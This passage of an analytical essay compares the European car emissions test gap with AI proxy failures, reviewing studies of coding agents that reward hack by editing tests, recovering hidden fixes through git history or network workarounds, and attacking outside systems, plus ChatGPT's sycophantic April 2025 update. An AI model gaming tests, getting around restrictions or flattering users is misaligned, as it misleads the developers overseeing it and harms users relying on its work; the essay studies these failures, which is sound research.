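From September 2017, the EU phased in a more realistic procedure, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). This changed the proxy, and it worked rather well. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap for cars registered in 2018 at 30% against the old test and about 8% against the new one.

The gap later rose above 8%. ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values*, published in 2020, had warned that the early result came from only 526 cars and would probably change. By January 2024, ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* was reporting 14% for cars registered in 2022. The 2026 report uses later data from the same website and gives a lower figure of about 12% for 2023, with signs of levelling off in 2024. On these later figures, the gap grew by roughly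 two percentage points a year under the old test up to 2016, and by less than one a year under the new test.

Fuel meters built into cars now provide better data than drivers' logs. Since 2021, new cars with an engine have had to carry a meter that records fuel and distance. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, and found a gap of 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. The meters probably give higher figures than the website because they cover more company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. Comparing the 19% with the website's 37% for 2016 would therefore understate the improvement.

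The Dutch research institute TNO (2023) reports that the new test cut the average gap from 50% to about 15%, but that a car's official figure now predicts its own road consumption less well than before. A car with a lower official figure doesn't necessarily use less fuel. Wahi points out that wrong rankings are what make a proxy harmful, and according to TNO's evidence, the new test made the ranking worse.

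The largest remaining failure is in plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or fuel. Their official figure depends on the "utility factor", the share of driving that the regulations assume to be electric, which is set far too high. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official figure. For 2024, the campaign group Transport and Environment calculated 145 grams per kilometre against an official 24, as reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Tietge and colleagues had already found gaps of around 250% or more in small samples under the old test, and the new test kept the assumption that causes them. Adding plug-in hybrids to the other cars raises the average gap for 2021 to 2023 from 18% to 47%.

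Official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 15%. The drop in road emissions came from electric cars. Among cars with an engine, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

### Who gained, and how many were involved

Some manufacturers benefited from the gap. As Tietge and colleagues point out, a company with less realistic figures can meet its CO2 target more cheaply, so the rules penalised the more honest ones. The gap cost buyers about €400 a year more in fuel than they expected, and it cost 11 governments a total of about €10 billion in vehicle tax in 2016.

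The same interest appears in the current argument over plug-in hybrids. Regulators corrected the utility factor in 2025 and plan a second correction for 2027. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The Next Web reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled.

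Díaz and colleagues found a gap at all 19 of the largest makes, with averages ranging from 9% at Toyota to 26% at Renault and Fiat, again excluding plug-in hybrids. But these makes have only about eleven separate owners, because Audi, SEAT, Škoda and VW belong to one group and several other makes also share an owner.

However, all eleven faced the same test, so the whole gap could be a defect in that shared method. Most of it looks like one, since about 22 of the 30 percentage points disappeared when the test changed. The rest is harder to explain that way, because the gap began to widen again after regulators replaced the test but kept up the pressure, as we would expect if the failure were structural. It widened quickly for plug-in hybrids, but only slightly and slowly for ordinary cars, where the growth may already have stopped.

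The failure also didn't have to become so large. In a 2017 statement in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT noted that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where the fuel figures that buyers see are close to what cars really use.

### How the two cases score

| Test | Goblins | European cars (CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a fix | Not yet tested; GPT-5.5 began training before the fix | Partial; the proxy change cut the gap from 30% to 8%, then it rose to about 12% |
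| Gain from keeping the proxy | Little; OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward | Strong; carmakers save money and oppose further correction |
| Falling detectability | No; counting a word is easy | No; measurement improved from drivers' logs to meters in every new car with an engine |
| Spread across firms | One company | About eleven independent groups, all under one test |
| Best reading | Local bug, provided that later models stay clean | Structural, with a large shared-method part |

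The tests separate the two cases, but only after some corrections. By a simple count, both failures "came back after a fix" and "appeared in many systems".

The first correction to the criteria is to trace a failure's cause before counting its return as evidence. For a language model, this means finding out when training began, what data went into it and whether the fix was in place by then. Companies don't usually publish these details. Without them, a return within a few months of a fix deserves little weight, because the next model may already have been in training when the fix was made.

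The kind of fix that came first also matters. The Codex instruction was a patch that only told the model to hide a habit, so it isn't surprising that the model still has it. Removing the Nerdy reward and replacing the driving cycle both changed the measure itself, so a return of the failure after either would be much more informative. The size of the return should also be recorded, because a yes-or-no test would give the same result for a gap that fell from 30% to 8% and went back to 30% as for one that fell to 8% and rose only to 12%. Only the first would justify saying that better measures don't help.

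Measuring spread means counting independent decisions, not models or brands. Three models from one company may be a single observation if they share training data. Eleven carmakers are better evidence, but they still can't show what would have happened under a different test, so the American comparison adds more than a twelfth European manufacturer would.

This exercise can't calibrate the third test. Neither failure became harder to detect, which in the case of the cars contradicts the structural reading's prediction. Evidently, a structural failure can remain visible for years if the people who see it can't change the measure. But both cases were included because someone had traced their causes, so the exercise excludes any failure that became too well hidden to trace.

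The two cases also differ in who games the measure. Carmakers gamed a measure that regulators had set, and profited from it. In the goblin case, the model's training exploited a measure that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI wanted the result gone. A coding agent that cheats on its training tests is closer to the goblin case in this respect, because the cheating misleads the company that trains it. If the company then advertises the agent's test scores to customers, the situation is closer to the carmakers' case.

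## Check whether the failure returns after a fix

Anyone could check whether the goblins had gone by counting how often the word appeared. Test-gaming by coding agents is harder to check. By the time engineers have closed an exploit, their company has usually also trained a more capable model, which can solve many of the old tasks without cheating. If the new model cheats less, the fix may have worked, or the old tasks may simply have become easy.

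### Three grains and two sets of tasks

The first step is to describe the failure at three levels, from narrow to broad. For the agent that edited its test file, the narrowest description covers only that exploit. The middle one covers any tampering with whatever checks the work. The broadest covers the proxy failure however it occurs.

After engineers lock the file, the agent might write code that recognises the test inputs. That counts as a return only under the broadest definition of the failure. If the agent instead changes the program that runs the tests, the same class of failure has also returned, but the original exploit has not.

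The next step is to record whether the fix was a patch or a proxy change, and to make sure that it reached the model under test (it hadn't reached GPT-5.5 when the goblins came back). The failure then needs two measurements, one on the old tasks and one on tasks at the edge of the new model's ability, meaning tasks it solves in some attempts and fails in others when it has no way to cheat.

The figures in this example are invented. "Honest success" is how often the model solves the tasks in a sealed environment, and "cheating" is how often it games them in the ordinary one.

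| | Honest success | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old tasks | 50% | 40% |
| New model, old tasks | 95% | 5% |
| New model, hardest new tasks | 50% | 40% |

On tasks where the new model succeeds half the time, it cheats as often as the old model did, so the fix has made no visible difference. Engineers who rerun only the old tasks will miss this, because they will see cheating fall from 40% to 5%. The old model solved half of those tasks honestly, and the new one solves nearly all of them. If the new model had cheated only 10% of the time on tasks where it succeeds half the time, ability couldn't explain the fall, and the fix (or some other change in training) would be the main cause.

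The adjustment also affects what users experience. If a tenth of their work is at the edge of the new model's ability, it will cheat on 8.5% of their work overall. If they give the better model harder jobs, so that half the work is at the edge, it will cheat on 22.5%, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Harder tasks don't always bring more cheating, because the cheating can be harder too. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of small models that had learned to cheat in training, reports lower cheating rates on LeetCode, a set of difficult programming problems, than on the easier HumanEval. The highest rate on LeetCode was 14%, and the paper suggests that the hacks were harder to carry out there. So it's worth counting failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, since an agent that fails now may succeed once it is more capable.

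### Telling the model not to cheat

An instruction is the easiest fix to try. In June 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of several instructions in a post called *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Rogero reproduces the results. The model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, as did a longer appeal that said the code would help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

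Rogero's table doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. All five rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per prompt. The difference between 80% and 70% would then be two runs, which is too small to show that asking for intended methods backfired. The results do show that no instruction came close to stopping the cheating.

In tests from February and March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. According to Rogero, the model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The two 80% figures come from different tasks, so their match doesn't mean that nothing changed in between. They show that the proxy failure was still common on some tasks, but not what any fix had done.

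A better comparison uses impossible tasks, such as coding problems that nobody can solve as stated. No model can pass them honestly, however capable it is, so the difficulty stays the same from one model to the next. Anthropic ran such tasks on Opus 4.6 and on the newer, more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how often each model cheated, according to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

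| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in every row, and its greater ability can't explain the difference. Instructions not to cheat also worked better. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more when told not to, while the same instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate by more than two thirds. This is progress at the limit of the models' ability, and someone defending the local-bug reading can fairly cite it.

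The progress is also limited. Without an instruction, Mythos Preview still cheated on more than a third of the impossible coding problems, and the improvement in that condition could be as little as three runs out of 40. The figures come from the company that sells both models. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case. The same summary, on the companion page *Section 4a*, reports that Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to take a shortcut in about 0.05% of training episodes. That is only one kind of cheating, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but adds that, like Opus 4.6, it can "sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success".

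### Closing one leak after another

Exploits in which an agent finds the answer instead of working it out have a longer record of fixes. Engineers build many training tasks for coding agents from real software projects. They take a copy of the project from before somebody fixed a particular fault, ask the agent to fix it, and run the tests that the real fix passed. But these projects use git, which keeps a history of every change. If the copy contains later history, the agent can look up the real fix.

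Xiaomi ran into this leak while developing MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the team removed the history from its training environments and then repeatedly confirmed that the model showed no reward hacking. On this account, the leak was a local bug that the team fixed.

Alibaba's Qwen team started with a similar repair, but the failure returned. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says the engineers removed the links and labels that led to later versions of each project. Later in training, the agents began trying to reconnect their copy to GitHub, the website that hosts the originals, or to download the history with other commands. The engineers couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing packages. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a word such as "curl"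 or "git", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting the agents' work by hand, they reported that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated".

The first patch stopped one exploit, but the same class of exploit returned. The second patch apparently stopped the class for the rest of that training run. With it in place, the agent's average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, which looks more like persistence than cheating. However, a rule that recognises certain words covers only the routes its writers anticipated, and the team doesn't report a separate test on harder tasks.

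Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied what models do once the leak is gone. He tested eight recent models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 unseen tasks from the large projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. He removed all later history, blocked the network and let the agents read files but not change them. Each model tried each task three times.

Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway, typically after starting with honest work and getting stuck. They looked for later versions of the project, then searched git's internal storage, and in some cases scanned the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. The searches all failed because the answer wasn't there.

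Gui also comes close to measuring the edge of a model's ability. He judged difficulty by how much a task's score varied between attempts, which picks out tasks that a model solves only some of the time. More models tended to search on tasks with more variation. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label, both among those with the least variation.

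Gui's results don't give a cheating rate, because he pools the three runs and one search is enough to count. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. Gui says that on one task, which involved a build failure, looking through installed packages was ordinary engineering. He also had no earlier measurements of the same models for comparison. He believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but he didn't have access to their training. If he is right, the habit would be a shared-method defect, and cleaner training environments could end it.

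The two models with a known history behaved differently. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a later model from Xiaomi, searched for the answer on at least three of the tasks, not counting the one about building software. Both the model and the tasks had changed, so this isn't a clear case of a fix failing. Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui regarded as cheating, and he concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones.

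But Rogero describes Cursor's audit of 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. Opus 4.8 may take an answer that is within reach but not search for one that isn't. Or the two studies may differ on what counts as honest, since Gui includes routine browsing of a project's full history. Either way, "resolved" is too strong a description.

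### What better locks can do

Patches can still reduce cheating with little effect on how many tasks models complete. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman compared ordinary test environments with hardened ones that restricted access to files and to the grading process. Hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

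*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested how much effort models would put into a hack. Five models played the word game Wordle with the solution stored in a file on the computer. There were six levels of difficulty in getting to the solution, from openly accessible to encrypted and buried among many folders. The average hack rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Two models cheated every time when the file was in plain view and never when it wasn't.

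A fix that works by making cheating harder will probably become less effective as models become more capable, and may also become less effective as tasks get longer. In Thaman's benchmark, models rarely cheated on tasks with one or two steps, cheated moderately more often on tasks with up to four, and cheated far more often on tasks with five. His 0.8% figure is an average over all the tasks, so it doesn't show how well hardening worked on the longest ones.

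In the most serious case of a patch failing, OpenAI discovered in early July 2026 that models in training had been misusing one of its internal systems for over two months. By Rogero's account, it withdrew their access and closed the weaknesses they had exploited, but continued the training. Within days, the models had found a new way to misuse the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The weaknesses OpenAI closed were local bugs, and fixing them did not stop the broader behaviour.

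### Why cheating comes back

Reinforcement learning favours cheating more strongly when honest work succeeds less often. Suppose that a shortcut works one time in five, and that an agent tries the shortcut and honest work equally often. If the task is easy and honest work succeeds four times in five, training rewards honest work four times as often as the shortcut. But training rewards the shortcut ten times as often as honest work on a hard task where honest work succeeds one time in 50.

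*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) shows the effect experimentally. When models trained on hard problems, about 20% of which they could solve at the start, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. On easier problems, 60% of runs did, and the hacking began 70 training steps later on average. The *Countdown-Code* experiments fit the same explanation, because the models began to cheat at about the point where their honest results levelled off or fell.

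This matters for fixes because developers choose hard problems on purpose. The Qwen team removed overly easy examples from its training data so that the model could learn from its failures, and Gui originally chose difficult tasks for the same reason. Developers will want harder problems for a more capable model, and success without cheating will be rare again on those problems. A patch that worked for the old model then faces the same pressure as before. The Qwen team's training curves show this on a small scale. With only the first patch in place, the agent learned more ways to retrieve the answer as it became more capable.

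Training may also teach something more general than a set of tricks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. They made two copies of each of several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

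Early in o3's training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while that of users and developers changed much less.

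Suppose engineers replace a bad test with a good one. A model that has learned to write working code will pass the good test, but so will a model that has learned to satisfy graders. Training can't penalise the second model, because it does everything the new test rewards. The difference will show up on a task where the grader is wrong or absent. If the second model fails there, that would count as a return of the original failure, described in the broadest terms, even though the fix was sound.

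Fixing an exploit after a model has been rewarded for using it may also not undo what the model learned. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that researchers had deliberately trained to hack. Telling it what the grader preferred, again through invented documents, shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

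These experiments have limits. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that people used. The upward trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Finally, the experiments studied only one training method, reinforcement learning with automatic graders. If companies could train good agents another way, the tendency might disappear.

### Fixes that change what training teaches

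Some fixes change the training itself instead of closing exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) changes how strongly training reinforces each answer. In an environment where two small Qwen models could cheat, this method cut the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% for one and from 75.2% to 16.0% for the other. Their LeetCode scores rose from 11.5 to 20.1 and from 14.0 to 24.5, presumably because they spent more of their training on solving problems. The method comes closer to changing the proxy than locking a file does, but the models still cheated about one time in six in the environment where they had trained.

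The best-known fix of this kind, inoculation prompting, has a different aim. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating was possible. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. The researchers then tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. When they later tested the model without that prompt, the wider misbehaviour was 75 to 90% lower, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

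Inoculation stops the model from generalising from "I cheat on tests" to worse conduct, but the model still cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced this result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. The paper also cites another group's replication, which found no measurable benefit. By this test, inoculation leaves the proxy failure in place and removes one of its consequences. That may be more valuable than fixing the failure itself, but it isn't evidence that test-gaming is curable.

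Dubiński and colleagues found that the consequence can come back too. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that gave an innocent explanation for them, a method called inoculation. Without the prompt, the model seemed fine. When they restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, even in the version closest to Anthropic's training. In another test, a prompt with the opposite meaning could also bring back the behaviour that inoculation had suppressed.

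These experiments were small and did not use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons the technique should work better at Anthropic. One is that Anthropic's models reason before they answer, and adding reasoning to the training data reduced the problem in their tests. Another is that cheating on a test is less closely associated with malice than the behaviours they studied.

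Standard safety training, a more ordinary fix, shows the same weakness on a larger scale. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their cheating models this training, using chat conversations. Misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Testing only on tasks like those in the safety training would have made the problem look solved.

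### Which grain the evidence supports

The local-bug explanation fits individual exploits well. When engineers patch a particular exploit, it usually stops, and Thaman's figures suggest that patching has little downside.

When a fix targets a class of exploits, the evidence mostly suggests that the failure returns. The Qwen agents found new routes to the same answers after the first patch, and OpenAI's models returned to misusing the same system within days. In Gui's study, models kept searching even after the answers had been removed. But the Qwen team's second patch seems to have held, and Opus 4.8 didn't search at all in Gui's sealed environment. Developers can apparently close off a class of exploits with enough work, at least for a while.

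The coarsest grain needs more care. Coding agents have gone on passing, or trying to pass, tests without doing the job from METR's 2025 experiment through to late 2026, despite instructions, locks and blockers. This counts heavily against the claim that test-gaming as a whole is a local bug. But it isn't quite a return after a fix, since passing the tests remained the measure throughout. All these fixes were patches, apart from the changes to training, so their failure at this grain can't separate a shared-method defect from a structural dynamic. Nor is the trend all in one direction, as Mythos Preview's lower rates on impossible tasks show. (Whether a lower measured rate means less cheating or less detected cheating is a separate question.)

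To separate those two hypotheses, a developer would have to publish what happened after it changed the proxy, including the results of a search for new failures at the edge of the new model's ability. None of the developers discussed here has done so.

Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes a forecast that can be checked. Based mainly on extensive use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it describes agents that cheat on very difficult tasks and oversell unfinished work, most often near the limits of their ability. It gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. Both figures apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as today's are for current ones, so greater ability alone wouldn't make the predictions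 come true. The essay also predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

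## Check who gains from keeping the proxy

The second test is who gains while the proxy stays in place. A company that sells a coding agent has a good reason to stop it cheating, because customers who pay for working code tend to notice when they don't get it. A company that sells a chatbot may have less reason to stop sycophancy. If people enjoy flattery and come back for more, sycophancy improves the company's figures, and a fix could make them worse.

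### Telling a motive from a delay

The next question after who gains is who bears the harm. If the same people do both, a bad proxy is unlikely to last. Dantzig, for example, would have had to eat his own menus. A third question is whether the people harmed can see it, since nobody complains about a loss they haven't noticed. The last question is what the developer would lose by changing the measure. It may lose sales, and it may also have to build a replacement or discard improvements that came with the fault.

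Unlike the goblins, which benefited nobody, the old European car test benefited carmakers, who stood to lose from a stricter one. Drivers and governments paid for this, and a driver who kept no fuel log had little chance of noticing.

These answers can establish a motive, but companies also keep bad measures because nobody has got round to replacing them. In both cases, outsiders see a fault that lasts for months. The company's response after it learned of the fault is better evidence.

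| Evidence | Suggests an incentive | Suggests slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal decisions | Managers knew of the fault and preferred the figures it improved | Nobody was measuring the fault, or nobody had a remedy |
| Launches against warnings | Staff had described this particular harm before the launch | The warning was vague, or came afterwards |
| Reversals | The company acts only when the fault starts to cost it money or reputation | The company acts soon after it learns of the fault, even at a cost to itself |

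A company can of course be both slow and self-interested, so the rows won't always agree.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update failed. OpenAI trains each update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This time it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

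Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares the results with those for the old one. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The new version did well, but it had been trained partly to earn approval, and the tests largely measured approval. The company's other automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

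Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says it then had to choose between holding back the update because of these subjective impressions and releasing it because users who had tried it liked it. It released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a quick patch. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

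Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, tell the same story from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, but they describe a more specific warning. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this candidate, known internally as HH. The two accounts are compatible if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters for the second row of the table because, by the employees' account, OpenAI overruled people who had identified the fault, rather than just a vague unease.

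The employees' accounts also help show who gained. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to HH. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, which makes the return rate a usable proxy, but people also return to things that flatter them.

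OpenAI also seems to have been slow to act on sycophancy. It had been discussing the risk for some time, but its tests weren't ready, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did withdraw HH within days, while the A/B test figures were still good. But the rollback is weaker evidence against an incentive than the launch is for one, because by Sunday HH had become a public embarrassment and keeping it would also have hurt OpenAI.

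### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI quickly rolled HH back to its predecessor, GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. The company didn't release a less validating default model until August.

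If OpenAI had gone back further, it would mainly have lost capability, so it had a strong reason to keep the model despite its sycophancy. This complicates the explanation that a company keeps flattery because flattery sells. The result for users was the same, but the remedy is different. A company in this position needs a way to remove the fault without losing the improvements, whereas a company that profits from the fault needs a reason to remove it.

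Some of the people harmed were unable to recognize it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. These cases don't show how many crises a less agreeable model would have prevented. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. But if heavy use contributes to the harm even slightly, a company that judges its product by how often people return will count some harmful use as success.

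OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch approval process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. If it keeps to this, the change is more than a patch, because launch decisions will depend partly on a new measure. But its list of changes doesn't include dropping user feedback as a reward signal or user approval as a test, so it only partly replaces the proxy.

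GPT-5, the default from August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team at Stanford and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The improvement had a downside for OpenAI, because some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend.

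In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". By the end of November, customers could choose the chatbot's personality, including a "friendly" one.

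This is good evidence that the pressure was real. But more people might also use ChatGPT daily because it became faster or better at finding things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose account ends in November 2025, don't report what staff changed to meet the goal. Showing that the incentive brought sycophancy back would require evidence of a later model that did worse on OpenAI's own sycophancy tests and that OpenAI released anyway because it kept users coming back. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, a sycophantic model, but that doesn't show whether the company changed what it rewards in its other models.

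How the company earns its money also affects whether it gains from keeping the proxy. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve with every extra conversation, so the company mainly needs that person to stay subscribed. With advertising, every extra visit lets it sell more ads. A move from subscriptions towards advertising would therefore give the company more reason to keep a proxy based on use, even if nobody there wanted a more flattering chatbot.

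### Do people prefer the flatterer?

One bad launch can't show whether users generally reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. They first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what a user has done. From a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, they selected 2,000 posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

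In two of the experiments, about 800 people each read a dispute and imagined that they were the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. Some then saw a reply that took their side, and others saw one that agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what they had done.

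| Effect of the approving version, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher (first experiment) | 13% higher |

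People also trusted the approving version's ability and honesty more. So the answers that made people less willing to repair a relationship got better ratings. A company that trains on those ratings will reinforce those answers, even if no one there intends to.

The harm was also hard for users to see. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants praised the chatbot as objective, fair or honest about equally often in both conditions. In the published version's experiment that varied the label on the replies, people rated an answer lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the answer affected their judgement just as much. Warning labels are therefore unlikely to help much. The other person in the quarrel, who might have received an apology, never sees the conversation.

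The comparison has a weakness, though, because the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. The conflicts in the live experiment were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the people it condemned may have been in the right and had good reason to prefer the other version. People also preferred the flattering reply in the experiments with imagined disputes, where this is less of a problem because independent readers had already judged the behaviour. But none of the three experiments tested an adviser that takes the user's feelings seriously and still mentions the other person's side, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Switching to such an adviser might reduce people's intention to return by much less than 13%.

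People also stated that intention right after only one conversation. The A/B test of HH recorded what users did, and its results were consistent with what people said, but it covered only a short period. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend may think less of the adviser a year later. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because training and user preference both encourage it. Their evidence supports this conclusion for immediate preference, which companies can measure most easily.

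### Training for an audience's approval

Cheng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to flatter, so they didn't test whether training for approval produces bad behaviour without such an instruction. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then reinforced the version most of the audience preferred.

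The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, so an invented selling point could win as easily as a true one. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout, but in one example the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the description hadn't mentioned silicone.

The table gives the results for the variant that also learned to predict the audience's comments. The first column shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one on new items, where 50% would be a tie. The other columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, judged that a message contained false or misleading claims.

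| Task and model | Contests won | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation in the last row, the paper's most striking figure, amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts instead became more accurate while also winning more often. El and Zou counted ten combinations of model and problem, with problems such as populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and the problem grew in nine of them.

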